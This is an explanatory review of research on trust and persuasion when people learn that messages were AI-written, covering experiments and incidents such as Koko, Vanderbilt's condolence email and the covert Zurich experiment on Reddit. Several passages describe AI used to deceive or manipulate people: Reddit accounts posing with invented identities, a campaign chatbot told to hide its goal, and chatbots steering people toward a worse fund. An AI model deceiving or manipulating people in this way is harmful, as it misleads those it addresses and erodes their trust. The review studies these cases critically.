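Lying does less additional damage than the invented numbers above would suggest. Participants had little goodwill left to lose, though, since they had all just received less money than they expected, and even the company that had been open about its AI scored well below the middle of the scale. A friend or a trusted agency has more goodwill to lose. The insurer also used AI to decide something, which people may resent more than using it to write. And the study still doesn't separate the effect of denial from that of late discovery, because only the participants who had heard the denial were surprised to learn about the AI.

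### An experiment that would separate them

A small extension of the CDC study could measure delay, concealment and exposure separately. It would keep the same four posts and use six groups, four of which would learn about the AI late.

| Group | When participants learn of the AI | What they learn about the missing label | Who tells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Nothing | Nobody |
| 2 | With each post | The label is there | The CDC |
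| 3 | After the last post | The CDC left it off by mistake | The CDC |
| 4 | After the last post | The CDC left it off by mistake | News reports |
| 5 | After the last post | The CDC decided to leave it off | The CDC |
| 6 | After the last post | The CDC decided to leave it off | News reports |

Group 6 repeats the original late condition. Comparing groups 2 and 3 gives the effect of delay, since in both the CDC itself discloses the AI and hides nothing on purpose. Comparing group 5 with group 3, and group 6 with group 4, gives the effect of concealment, since each pair differs only in the CDC's intention. Comparing group 4 with group 3, and group 6 with group 5, gives the effect of exposure, since each pair differs only in who broke the news. The design would also show whether exposure matters only when the CDC hid the AI on purpose. Readers might not mind a newspaper report about a forgotten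 label but be outraged by one about a cover-up.

Every late notice should refer only to the four posts, so that participants don't also learn about a broader practice. Group 2 should see a reminder of the label just before rating the CDC, at the same point where the others read their notice. Participants should also rate the posts again at the end.

Such a study would not have to be much larger than the original. If concealment accounts for half of the 0.51-point fall, its effect is a *d* of about 0.18, given a standard deviation of 1.43. An 80% chance of detecting that effect requires nearly 500 people on each side of the comparison. Groups 3 and 4 together form one side and groups 5 and 6 the other, so each group needs about 250 people and the whole study about 1,500. The comparison between groups 2 and 3 would have only 250 people on each side, so it would reliably detect a delay effect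 only of 0.36 points or more. Having participants also rate the CDC before the notice would make all the comparisons more precise, but some might guess the study's purpose.

Two more groups would be worth adding. One would see the badge denying AI use, which Long and colleagues have already designed, and later learn that it was false. The other would learn that the CDC had hidden something unrelated to AI, such as paying an advertising agency to write the posts. If trust fell as far in that group as in group 6, readers were objecting to the secrecy rather than to the use of AI.

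## Cases in which recipients found out afterwards

Three well-documented incidents between 2023 and 2025 drew public reactions to messages that turned out to be machine-written: a mental health service's supportive messages, a university's condolence email and a covert experiment on a debating forum. They show what people complain about outside the laboratory, when no researcher is asking them to rate messages. However, in two of the incidents, recipients could have known from the start that AI was involved.

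### Koko's supportive messages

Koko is a nonprofit whose users ask strangers for emotional support and offer it in return. On Discord, a chat platform, its bot asks a person in distress a few questions, then sends a short description of the problem to another user, who replies anonymously. In October 2022, Koko let these helpers generate a reply with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and then edit, send or reject it. The test lasted a few days and involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages.

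Rob Morris, a co-founder of Koko, wrote on Twitter on 6 January 2023 that recipients had rated AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone (*p* < 0.001), and that response times had halved, to well under a minute. He wrote that Koko had nevertheless dropped the feature because "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

Morris soon rejected the natural reading of this, that recipients liked the messages until they learned how Koko's helpers wrote them. In an interview for Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he explained that the "people" who learned this were himself and his team. He said recipients had known all along, because Koko explained the bot when they signed up and each assisted message carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". He repeated in a statement from Koko (2023)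 that recipients saw this note every time. If so, recipients did not find out afterwards, so nobody could have measured their reaction to finding out.

It is unclear how many recipients took in the note. Morris told a reporter for Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) that recipients "could decide to read or not". Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko promised "real people who truly get you" in the introduction to its Discord server. The high ratings may therefore come from readers who overlooked the note, or who saw it and didn't mind. The second possibility would be hard to reconcile with the experiments in which an AI label made people feel less heard.

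The ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. Helpers chose when to use a draft, so the assisted messages may have answered easier requests, and recipients may have given higher ratings for faster replies. Morris didn't report average ratings. If recipients rated all 30,000 assisted messages and at least as many others, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations, too small for a reader to notice, would be enough for *p* < 0.001.

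Morris's account of his own reaction is more informative, although it is only one person's. He compared the messages to an e-card, which we may value less than a physical card with the same words because nobody went to the shop for it. He wrote that a reply generated in three seconds "feels cheap somehow". He also told Vice that he learned to recognise the style over time and could pick out the drafts helpers had barely edited. His account matches the effort explanation, and he came to value the messages less even though he had known about the AI from the beginning.

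The public anger came mostly from Twitter users who had never received a Koko message. They objected that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without an ethics review or proper consent. Luke Stark, who studies information and media at Western University in Ontario, told Vice that deceiving such people should always cause concern. Morris answered that there had been no deception, that users consent when they join, and that the test would have been exempt from the usual consent rules. According to Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*, he also admitted that he could have worded his first tweet better.

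### Vanderbilt's condolence email

In February 2023, a gunman killed three students and injured five other people at Michigan State University. On 16 February, the equity, diversity and inclusion office of Peabody College, Vanderbilt University's education school, emailed its community about the shooting. The message was 297 words long, according to BuzzFeed News' *Vanderbilt University Staff Apologized For Using AI To Write An Email*, and urged readers to create "a safe and inclusive environment". Two deans and a graduate assistant signed it.

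A line in small print near the signatures read "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023", in the format academics use to cite a private conversation. The disclosure was part of the original message, but most readers would have reached it only after the condolences, much as Alex's readers learned about the chatbot after his thanks. Readers who missed it could learn of it the next day from the student newspaper, the Vanderbilt Hustler.

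Many people found Vanderbilt's email impersonal, according to CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting*, and thought one passage about "a culture of respect and understanding" was generic. One critic told the Hustler there was "a sick and twisted irony to making a computer write your message" about togetherness because "you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself".

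These complaints are about the text and the effort behind it. Nobody recorded what readers thought of the email before they noticed the ChatGPT line, so it is unclear whether its blandness had already bothered them. Official condolences are often bland. In the study by Nakano and colleagues, some of the Japanese readers called a text mechanical only after learning about the AI, and readers of the email may have reacted the same way.

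Nobody measured the loss of trust, but the college's response suggests that its leaders thought it serious. Nicole Joseph, the associate dean who ran the office, apologised on 17 February for "poor judgment". She wrote that using ChatGPT "in a time of sorrow" contradicted the college's values, according to *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (Los Angeles Times, 2023). The next day, she and the assistant dean, Hasina Mohyuddin, stepped back from their roles. Camilla Benbow, the dean of the college, said that the email had skipped the usual layers of review, and she also apologised for a message from "my administration".

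The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023) reported that Joseph and Mohyuddin returned on 11 April, 52 days after stepping back. One student told the paper that the email was a "careless mistake" and that further suspension would serve no purpose.

The office had named ChatGPT in the email, so critics could hardly accuse it of hiding the AI, but they objected anyway. The CDC had lost no trust by labelling its health posts, but a condolence, unlike a post about antibiotics, is worth little unless somebody felt it. The wording of the note may also have made things worse. "Paraphrase" suggests that someone on the staff reworded ChatGPT's output, but CBS News took the note to cover the entire statement, and readers could not tell how much thought the staff had added.

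### AI debaters on Reddit

The third incident involved real concealment. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies they find convincing. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. The researchers have asked the forum's moderators not to identify them.

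The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how the researchers assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For the first, the language models received only the post. For the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained further on past replies that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, a model picked the winner in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every reply for harmful content.

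| Reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |
| AI trained on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI that also had the poster's inferred traits | 18% | 13–25% |

The AI replies received deltas three to six times as often as human ones, and the personal information made almost no difference. The researchers analyzed 478 posts and left out the 583 that users had since deleted, but the missing posts can't explain the whole result. If users deleted posts equally often in each group and none of the deleted posts had led to a delta, the AI rates would still be about 4%, 8% and 8%.

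It is harder to say what made the replies persuasive. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) found that 43% of the 1,532 AI comments that the moderators later released claimed a personal or professional identity. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Users may therefore have awarded some of the deltas for invented experience instead of better arguments. The released comments don't show which of the three methods produced them, so outsiders can't check whether the false identities explain the differences in the table.

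The researchers also reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. This is consistent with readers assuming a human author by default, although Reddit's administrators had removed some of the accounts for breaking the site's terms.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and waited for its answer, so users found out only on 26 April, 40 days later. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said they would have refused permission if asked. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics commission, which had approved a different plan. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible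 and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised to coordinate with online communities before future experiments, but it considered the risks minimal and the findings too valuable to suppress. After the story spread, Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and 404 Media reported that Reddit was considering legal action. The university then announced that the researchers had decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

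The moderators' announcement drew about 1,500 comments. Trust was one of their themes, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), but nobody seems to have counted how many users felt deceived or how many didn't mind. The researchers wrote their draft while the experiment was still secret, so the delta figures can't show whether posters kept their new opinions after they learned of the experiment.

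### Who revealed the AI and what people objected to

| | Koko | Vanderbilt | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first revealed the AI | The co-founder, to the public | The sender, in the email's small print | The researchers, to the moderators |
| Who spread the news | Twitter users and the press | The student newspaper | The moderators |
| Notice with the message? | Yes, according to Koko | Yes | No |
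| Main objections | Lack of consent and ethics review | Impersonal text, lack of effort | Deception, lack of consent |
| What anyone measured | Ratings of the messages | Nothing | Deltas before the news |

In all three cases, the people responsible for the messages disclosed their use of AI first, and others then spread the news along with their criticism. Because none of the cases involved exposure alone, they can't confirm the experimental finding that exposure reduces trust more than admission does, although the Vanderbilt case shows that admission can damage trust too.

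The objections vary more than the experiments might suggest. Vanderbilt's critics wanted the senders to have done the thinking themselves, which is also what participants missed in Alex's thank-you email. The objections on Reddit had little to do with effort. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the researchers had crossed a line by "actively manipulating members" without asking. The moderators did not object in the same way to OpenAI, which had tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, because that research didn't deceive anyone in a live conversation.

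The Reddit users also had more to revise than Alex's friend did. The friend only has to reconsider how much Alex meant his thanks, because Alex is still a real person with a broken leg. A user who had sympathised with a rape survivor on r/ChangeMyView learned that the survivor did not exist. That would be a betrayal even if a human had written every word, so the same experiment with human actors would probably have caused much of the same anger.

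### Why the cases are hard to generalise from

None of the incidents has a suitable comparison group. We don't know how Vanderbilt's students would have received the same 297 words from a dean who had written them alone, or copied them from the previous year's condolences. Koko compared assisted and unassisted messages, but helpers chose which messages to write with AI. The Zurich researchers had no group of openly labelled AI accounts, which would have shown how much of the persuasion depended on secrecy.

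Many apparent cases also lack proof that AI wrote the text. In *We Got Hosed* (December 2026), The Martello Journal apologised for publishing work that its editors are "now very confident" a contributor had generated with AI. They relied on an anonymous tip and their own analysis, and the contributor denies the accusation. Readers in such cases are reacting to an accusation that may be false.

The most serious problem with relying on reported incidents is that they become news because people are angry. People also have AI write breakup texts, love letters and wedding vows, as the Associated Press reported in *‘I had AI write my breakup text’* (2026). When the recipient of such a message finds out, the two people usually settle it between themselves. Given how many people now write with chatbots, many discoveries must have ended in indifference, a joke or a private quarrel and gone unreported.

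## Whether the message still persuades after disclosure

The anger on r/ChangeMyView doesn't show whether users gave up the opinions they had taken from the AI accounts, because people can resent being manipulated and still believe what they were told.

Researchers have to measure persuasion by readers' responses to the topic, not to the text or its sender. They can record a reader's support for a proposal before and after the message, compare readers with people who never saw it, or count the money people give. Ratings of the text are a poor substitute, because people's ratings of a political message don't reliably show how much it persuades them, as Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*.

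### Policy arguments work with or without a label

Gallegos and colleagues had GPT-4o write four short messages, each supporting a position on a different topic. The topics were geoengineering, imported medicines, salaries for college athletes and social media companies' liability for harmful posts. The prompt asked for facts, expert sources and a quotation, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. They chose topics on which few people have firm views so that the messages would have a fair chance of persuading people. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their agreement with one of the positions from 0 to 100, read the message supporting it, and rated their agreement again.

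Readers saw a label naming the author before the message and again just above the text. The label named "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" for one group and a human policy expert for another. A third group read the same message with no author named.

| What readers learned about the author | Average rise in agreement (points out of 100) | Rated accuracy of the message (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
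| An expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.49 |
| A human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.75 |
| Nothing | 9.35 | 63.86 |

The message raised agreement by 9.74 points on average, with no significant differences between the groups. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the lack of a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the AI label, compared with no label, runs from −1.7 to +2.0 points, so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the message's effect.

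Attributing a message to a human expert may have made it slightly more persuasive than attributing it to an AI. When the researchers excluded participants who doubted their label, the human expert's lead over the AI grew to 1.8 points (*p* = 0.06), and older participants responded about three points less to the AI label than to the human one. Calling the AI an "expert" may also have made its messages more persuasive. Messages labeled "written by a chatbot" might persuade less, although newer evidence suggests that a label's wording matters only if it says something quite different.

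Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a much stronger persuader in July 2026. In their study, 1,500 British adults chatted for two to six turns with a campaign's chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. In every group, 98 to 99% of participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the label gave them little new information. The result is therefore less useful for judging ghostwritten messages, where readers don't know about the AI until it is disclosed.

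A further group read the same label and also the chatbot's instructions, which named the position it would argue for, its method and its orders not to reveal its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. These participants also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured heavier penalties for it. The AI label alone had neither of these effects. A disclosure can therefore weaken persuasion if it tells people what the sender is trying to do to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure caused these effects, because participants read about the intent, the method and the concealment together.

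Their prediction came from research on sponsored posts on Facebook. Readers of such posts respond to a disclosure when it reveals a persuasion attempt they hadn't recognised, and much less when the attempt is already obvious. "AI wrote this" reveals who wrote the message, but readers of a policy argument already know that somebody wants to convince them.

### Lower accuracy, unchanged support

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that an AI label can lower readers' ratings of an article without changing their views on its subject. They showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

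The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly lowered readers' interest in learning more about the policy. Support for a basic income fell by 0.02 points (*p* = 0.62), and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.11. The label also did not make readers more worried about misinformation in general.

The label came at the end, so most readers would have seen it only after reading the article. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to late disclosure. However, everyone read an article, so the researchers could not measure how much reading it changed support for a basic income. If it changed nobody's support, there was no persuasive effect for the label to undo.

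The drop in perceived accuracy was also smaller among the half of participants who had first read a short note explaining that generative AI can produce human-like text and that news media have begun to use it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points in this group, compared with about 0.24 among the others. Wang and colleagues had expected the note to make the label more damaging, and they suggest that it made AI seem normal instead. Surprise may explain some of the larger drop among participants who had not read the note.

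Rating a message credible is closer to believing it when the message makes a factual claim, such as one about food safety. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes an experiment in which 433 people rated eight posts that GPT-4 had generated in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. Some were accurate and some imitated common health rumours. A notice above some of the posts said that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". It lowered the credibility of the accurate posts and raised that of the false ones.

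The researchers attribute the rise to a mental shortcut of treating whatever a machine produces as objective. But that shortcut alone should have helped the accurate posts too. Perhaps the label also made readers less sure of their own judgment, whether they were inclined to believe a post or doubt it. A rumour may sound wrong partly because of who seems to be spreading it, and a sensible explanation may sound right because an informed person seems to be giving it. If AI could have written either, both impressions weaken. Khadpe and colleagues found much the same with John's messages, where the label pulled reactions to both apologies and accusations towards the middle.

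### Charity letters lose their effect

Niu, Wang and colleagues, in *AI helps until you say it does* (*Scandinavian Journal of Economics*), gave participants fundraising letters written by a person or an AI, some of them edited by the other. Only some participants learned where their letter came from. All the kinds of letter raised donations by similar amounts when nobody mentioned AI, but the increase disappeared when participants were told that AI was involved.

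After disclosure, the letter's effect on donors disappeared whether the AI had written the letter or only edited it. If donors were reacting to a lack of human effort, a letter that a person wrote and an AI corrected should have kept part of its effect. Either donors don't distinguish between AI writing and AI editing, or any mention of AI in an appeal for money puts them off.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that AI-written charity appeals raise more money than human-written ones, so charities could lose money if disclosure makes those appeals less persuasive. Wang and Liang (2026) used the introduction of a compulsory AI disclosure on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter as a natural experiment, and found that disclosure reduced the money raised. That drop may have causes other than the use of AI in the pitch, because Kickstarter backers are often paying for a product that AI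 may also have helped make.

### Why opinions and donations might differ

The simplest explanation is that a donor gives up money, while a reader who moves a slider from 50 to 60 gives up nothing. The donor may be partly looking for a reason not to give, and an AI label would provide one. If so, the letter's content matters little.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. So some people will follow advice they know comes from a machine, against their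 own financial interest, even when the bank's interest has been disclosed.

This also fits poorly with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that disclosing the motive halved the effect. Perhaps customers already assume that a bank promotes its own funds and so learned little from the disclosure, while an order to hide a persuasive goal is more shocking.

The kind of appeal may be a better explanation. The policy messages consisted of statistics and expert opinion, which readers can weigh without caring who wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues make this point, and expect a larger penalty for AI messages that use more human-sounding appeals. An index fund's merits are also a matter of fact. A fundraising letter, however, usually works by making the reader feel for somebody. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* reports that human fundraisers do better when they tell the story in the third person and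 AI fundraisers when they tell it in the first. The study tested credibility and competence as explanations, but found that donations followed the donor's empathic concern instead. A letter that raises money through shared feeling can therefore lose more of its effect when nobody felt anything while writing it.

Donors also have to trust the charity to spend their money well, whereas a reader can accept an argument about college athletes' pay from a source they dislike. Anything that lowers trust in the sender could therefore lower donations, even if the reader still agrees that the cause is good. This would explain why the fall in opinion of senders affects donations but not policy opinions.

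All three explanations fit the charity result, and the experiments differ in too many other ways to show which is right. A single study could distinguish them by using two letters about the same cause, such as malaria, one full of evidence and one about a particular child. Half of the readers of each letter would see an AI disclosure. All readers would rate their support for spending on malaria, then decide how much of a small bonus to give to the charity. If the cost of donating explains the result, disclosure should reduce donations after both letters without changing support for spending. If feeling explains it, disclosure should reduce both support and donations among readers of the letter about the child. If trust in the charity explains it, donations should fall most among readers whose trust in the charity fell most.

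### When the evidence for a belief disappears

In nearly all of these experiments, readers knew about the AI before or while they read. Someone who learns of it a week later has already weighed the arguments and perhaps repeated them to a friend. There is little direct evidence about such readers, but psychologists have studied similar situations for decades.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave participants false feedback on an unfamiliar task of telling things apart, leading some to believe they had done well and others badly. The researchers then explained that they had assigned the results at random beforehand. Although the feedback was therefore no evidence of ability, people told they had succeeded still rated their ability higher than people told they had failed. In the second of the two experiments, with 144 students, observers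 who had watched and overheard everything, including the explanation, also kept their false impressions of the participants.

Psychologists call it belief perseverance when people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) showed that this extends to beliefs about the world. Participants read two case studies suggesting that people who take risks make better firefighters, or worse ones, and still held the belief after learning that the cases were fictitious. Some participants had written down why the relationship might hold, and the researchers concluded that such explanations help a belief survive. People who have worked out why risk-takers should save more lives can still rely on that reasoning without the two cases.

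Learning that an AI wrote an argument discredits it far less than learning that its facts were invented. If beliefs persist after all the evidence for them is discredited, they should easily persist after readers learn that an AI wrote the argument. We therefore expect late disclosure to leave a reader's view of the policy nearly unchanged, especially if the reader has thought about the policy in the meantime.

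Perseverance should also protect the sender to some extent, since the observers in the 1975 experiment were judging another person, much as the recipient of a warm letter does. Ratings of senders do fall after disclosure, but a reader who spent a week thinking of Alex as a devoted friend should keep a better opinion of him than one who knew about the chatbot from the start. Zhu and Molnar's experiment doesn't test this because they told their readers straight after the email.

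Ross and colleagues found that participants' false beliefs about themselves mostly disappeared when the researchers explained both that the results were fake and how perseverance works, meaning how people keep impressions after losing the grounds for them. Explaining only that the results were fake was not enough.

### Learning late that a source is unreliable

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) is the most relevant recent test of whether it matters when people learn about a source, although it did not involve AI. Its 435 participants read a report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. A named man blamed a company for dumping toxic waste, and another man later said there was no evidence against the company. Some participants learned just before each statement whether the speaker was a journalist with a good record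 or a blogger who had spread misleading claims. Others learned this only after reading the statements and answering nine questions about what had happened and why. After 45 minutes of unrelated tasks, everyone rated how far they agreed that the company was to blame.

The speakers' reliability strongly affected whom readers blamed when they knew it in advance. These readers blamed the company more if a journalist had accused it, and less if a journalist had cleared it. Readers who found out late also rated the blogger as less credible than the journalist, but the speakers' reliability made no detectable difference to whom they blamed.

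A late AI disclosure might have a similar effect. Readers who did not yet know who was speaking believed the accusation about as much as readers who knew it came from a journalist, which matches the favourable default that Zhu and Molnar found. Hey and colleagues also cite several older persuasion experiments in which naming a source changed people's judgments only when it was named before the message.

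Two features of the study made it more likely to find that late news has no effect. Writing out answers about the fish may have fixed the accusation in readers' minds, as writing explanations seems to have done in the firefighter experiment. The researchers also chose the 45-minute delay so that any immediate effect of the late news would have time to fade. Readers may well have doubted the accusation for a few minutes after learning that it came from an unreliable blogger.

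### The sleeper effect

The idea that such doubts fade comes from research on the sleeper effect, a delayed rise in persuasion. In the Second World War, researchers found that an army propaganda film had changed American soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a meta-analysis of later studies, describes how this can happen. Someone receives a convincing message along with a reason to distrust it, which psychologists call a discounting cue. At first the cue makes the message less persuasive. Over time the person forgets the cue, or no longer connects it with the message, but still remembers the arguments, and so becomes more persuaded.

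One theory treats the message and the cue as two opposing influences that wear off at different speeds. We can write this as

opinion change after *t* weeks = *M* × 2^(−*t*/*h*ₘ) − *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*c)

where *M* and *C* are the initial strengths of the message and the cue, and *h*ₘ and *h*c are the times in which each loses half its force. Suppose a message is worth 10 points and loses half its force every six weeks, while the cue loses half every week. The table compares a cue strong enough to cancel the message with one worth a single point. All the numbers are invented.

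| Weeks after the message | Strong cue (10 points) | Weak cue (1 point) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With a strong cue to discount the message, the reader seems unmoved at first but is much closer to agreeing three weeks later. With a weak cue, persuasion only declines. Kumkale and Albarracín compared studies and found that this delayed increase in persuasion, called a sleeper effect, requires a message with a strong initial effect and a cue that substantially reduces that effect. The increase was larger when people were able and motivated to think about what they read.

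The timing of the cue matters too. The sleeper effect was so hard to reproduce that some reviewers advised giving up on it, until Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) obtained it reliably in a long series of experiments. Participants had to note the important arguments in the message, receive the cue after the message, and rate the communicator's trustworthiness immediately afterwards. The effect mostly failed to appear when the cue came first. The researchers attribute this to people remembering what they learn first for longer than what they learn later.

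The experiment by Nakano and colleagues nearly meets these conditions, but the researchers never asked participants for their own views on the subject of the campaign speech or the policy report. We therefore can't tell whether the speech had persuaded them.

If an AI disclosure works as a discounting cue, late disclosure would protect readers least, because its effect would fade while the arguments remained. For policy messages, however, an AI label hardly reduces persuasion, so there is little to recover. This delayed recovery, called a sleeper effect, is more plausible for charity appeals, where disclosure removes the whole gain. A donor who refuses today because an AI wrote the letter might give next month, having remembered the child in the story but forgotten the disclosure.

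### Corrections that arrive after the headline

Research on false news suggests the opposite. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people 36 headlines, half true and half false. Participants saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, alongside it, or just after reading it and rating its accuracy. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

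Tags shown after the headline reduced misjudgments by 25.3% compared with the control group, and tags shown alongside it reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown before it did little or nothing. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a late tag works like the answer to a quiz question, because people who have just made a judgment remember being told whether they were right.

Late tags have less of an advantage in undoing a false message than the overall results suggest. For false headlines alone, late tags lowered belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and simultaneous tags by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. The clear advantage of late tags came from true headlines, which people went on to believe more firmly. Most misjudgments remained even with the best-timed tag. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, which tested warnings before, during and after false headlines, found that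 their benefit faded with time.

Unlike a "false" tag, an AI disclosure doesn't indicate whether a claim is true. An AI-written argument may be sound, so a reader who clearly remembers the disclosure still has to decide whether it matters.

### What each line of research predicts

| Research | A reader's view of the topic just after late disclosure | The same reader some weeks later |
|---|---|---|
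| Belief perseverance | Changes little | Still changed little |
| Late news about a source's reliability | May dip briefly | Unaffected by the news |
| Sleeper effect | Falls, if the news is damaging enough | Moves back towards the message |
| Late corrections | Falls | Stays lower than after an up-front label |

The main disagreement is over how well people remember information that comes after a message. Research on the sleeper effect implies that they soon forget it, while Brashier and colleagues found that they remember it best. One difference is that Brashier's participants had judged each headline before they saw the tag, so it answered a question they already had in mind. Readers who have been wondering whether a person wrote a message may remember the disclosure for the same reason. That reason wouldn't apply to readers who never wondered, like most of Zhu and Molnar's participants,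 although surprise could also make the disclosure memorable.

Three of the four lines of research suggest that a policy argument will keep most of its persuasive effect after readers learn that a machine wrote it. The fourth concerns corrections that call the claim itself false, so the disagreement matters less for policy arguments than it seems. Experiments that disclosed the AI's role up front support the same conclusion, since readers who knew about it were persuaded about as much as those who didn't. A person who is angry at a campaign for its AI-written letters will probably still hold the view the letters persuaded them of.

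### The test that is still missing

Nobody seems to have measured people's views on a topic before an AI-written message, after it, and again after a late disclosure. Gallegos and colleagues revealed at the end of their study that an AI had written every message, which was a late disclosure for participants who had seen the human label or no label. But they did not then ask again how much participants agreed with the policy, which would have supplied the missing measurement.

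A repeat of the study could ask that question and then ask it again a month later, to see whether any dip recovers. It would need a group who answer the extra questions without hearing about the AI, because opinions drift back after any persuasive message. Unlike the original, it should not show participants their earlier ratings, since people may stick to a rating they can see. Another group could read about both the AI and the sender's aim, to test whether the disclosure that halved the chatbot's influence when given in advance also works afterwards.

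A study of donations would have to measure responses to the next appeal, because a donor who learns late that a message was machine-written has already given, like the customers in Luo and colleagues' sales experiment. A second gift depends on whether the donor still trusts the charity, so late disclosure could reduce later giving more than it reduces support for the cause in any poll.

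## How one discovery affects trust in later messages

A donor who learns that an AI wrote a charity's letter may doubt later letters from that charity and others, even those a person wrote, because letters usually don't show who wrote them. Researchers first measured this kind of doubt in 2019, using rental listings.

### Airbnb hosts and the replicant effect

Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to imagine choosing a host on a home-rental site like Airbnb. Participants read ten short profiles and rated each host's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Real hosts had written all the profiles, so the experiments varied only what participants believed about who wrote them. (The paper has the same main title as Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication*.)

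In the first experiment, with 389 participants, one group believed the hosts had written their own profiles. The other group watched a ten-second video of a fictional AI system that writes profiles for hosts, and saw a reminder of it on every profile. Average trust was 66.64 in both groups.

The 197 participants in the second experiment were told that an AI had written some of the profiles and the hosts had written the rest, but not which were which. They placed each profile on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated", then rated the host. For each step towards "AI-generated", trust was 2.5 points lower for hosts whose profiles earlier raters had found trustworthy and 0.8 points lower for the others, or about 13 and 4 points over the whole scale.

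When readers believe that some messages are machine-written and others are not, they tend to distrust the ones they suspect are machine-written. Researchers named this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

The second experiment does not show whether suspicion lowered trust or an unconvincing profile aroused suspicion. A third experiment, with 208 participants, therefore used profiles that a separate group had already judged as sounding like AI or like a person. The averages below are calculated from the published regression.

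| What participants knew | Human-sounding profiles | AI-sounding profiles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all of them | 69.3 | 71.1 | +1.8 |
| AI wrote some, with no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | −1.3 |
| AI wrote some, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 | −2.5 |
| AI wrote some, and participants guessed which before rating | 69.4 | 66.2 | −3.2 |

Compared with the first row, the gap moved against the AI-sounding profiles by a modest 3.1, 4.4 and 5.0 points on a 100-point scale. All three changes were significant after accounting for some people being more trusting than others. Without labels, the AI-sounding profiles lost only 0.9 points, and the rest of the change came from human-sounding profiles scoring slightly higher. That rise may be noise, or writers who happen to sound human could benefit from a mixed setting.

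Labeling the profiles made the effect larger, which helped to rule out the explanation that participants distrusted the mixed set because they couldn't tell who wrote what. Jakesch, French and colleagues suggest instead that readers pay attention to authorship only when it distinguishes one host from another, which it can't do when every profile comes from the same system.

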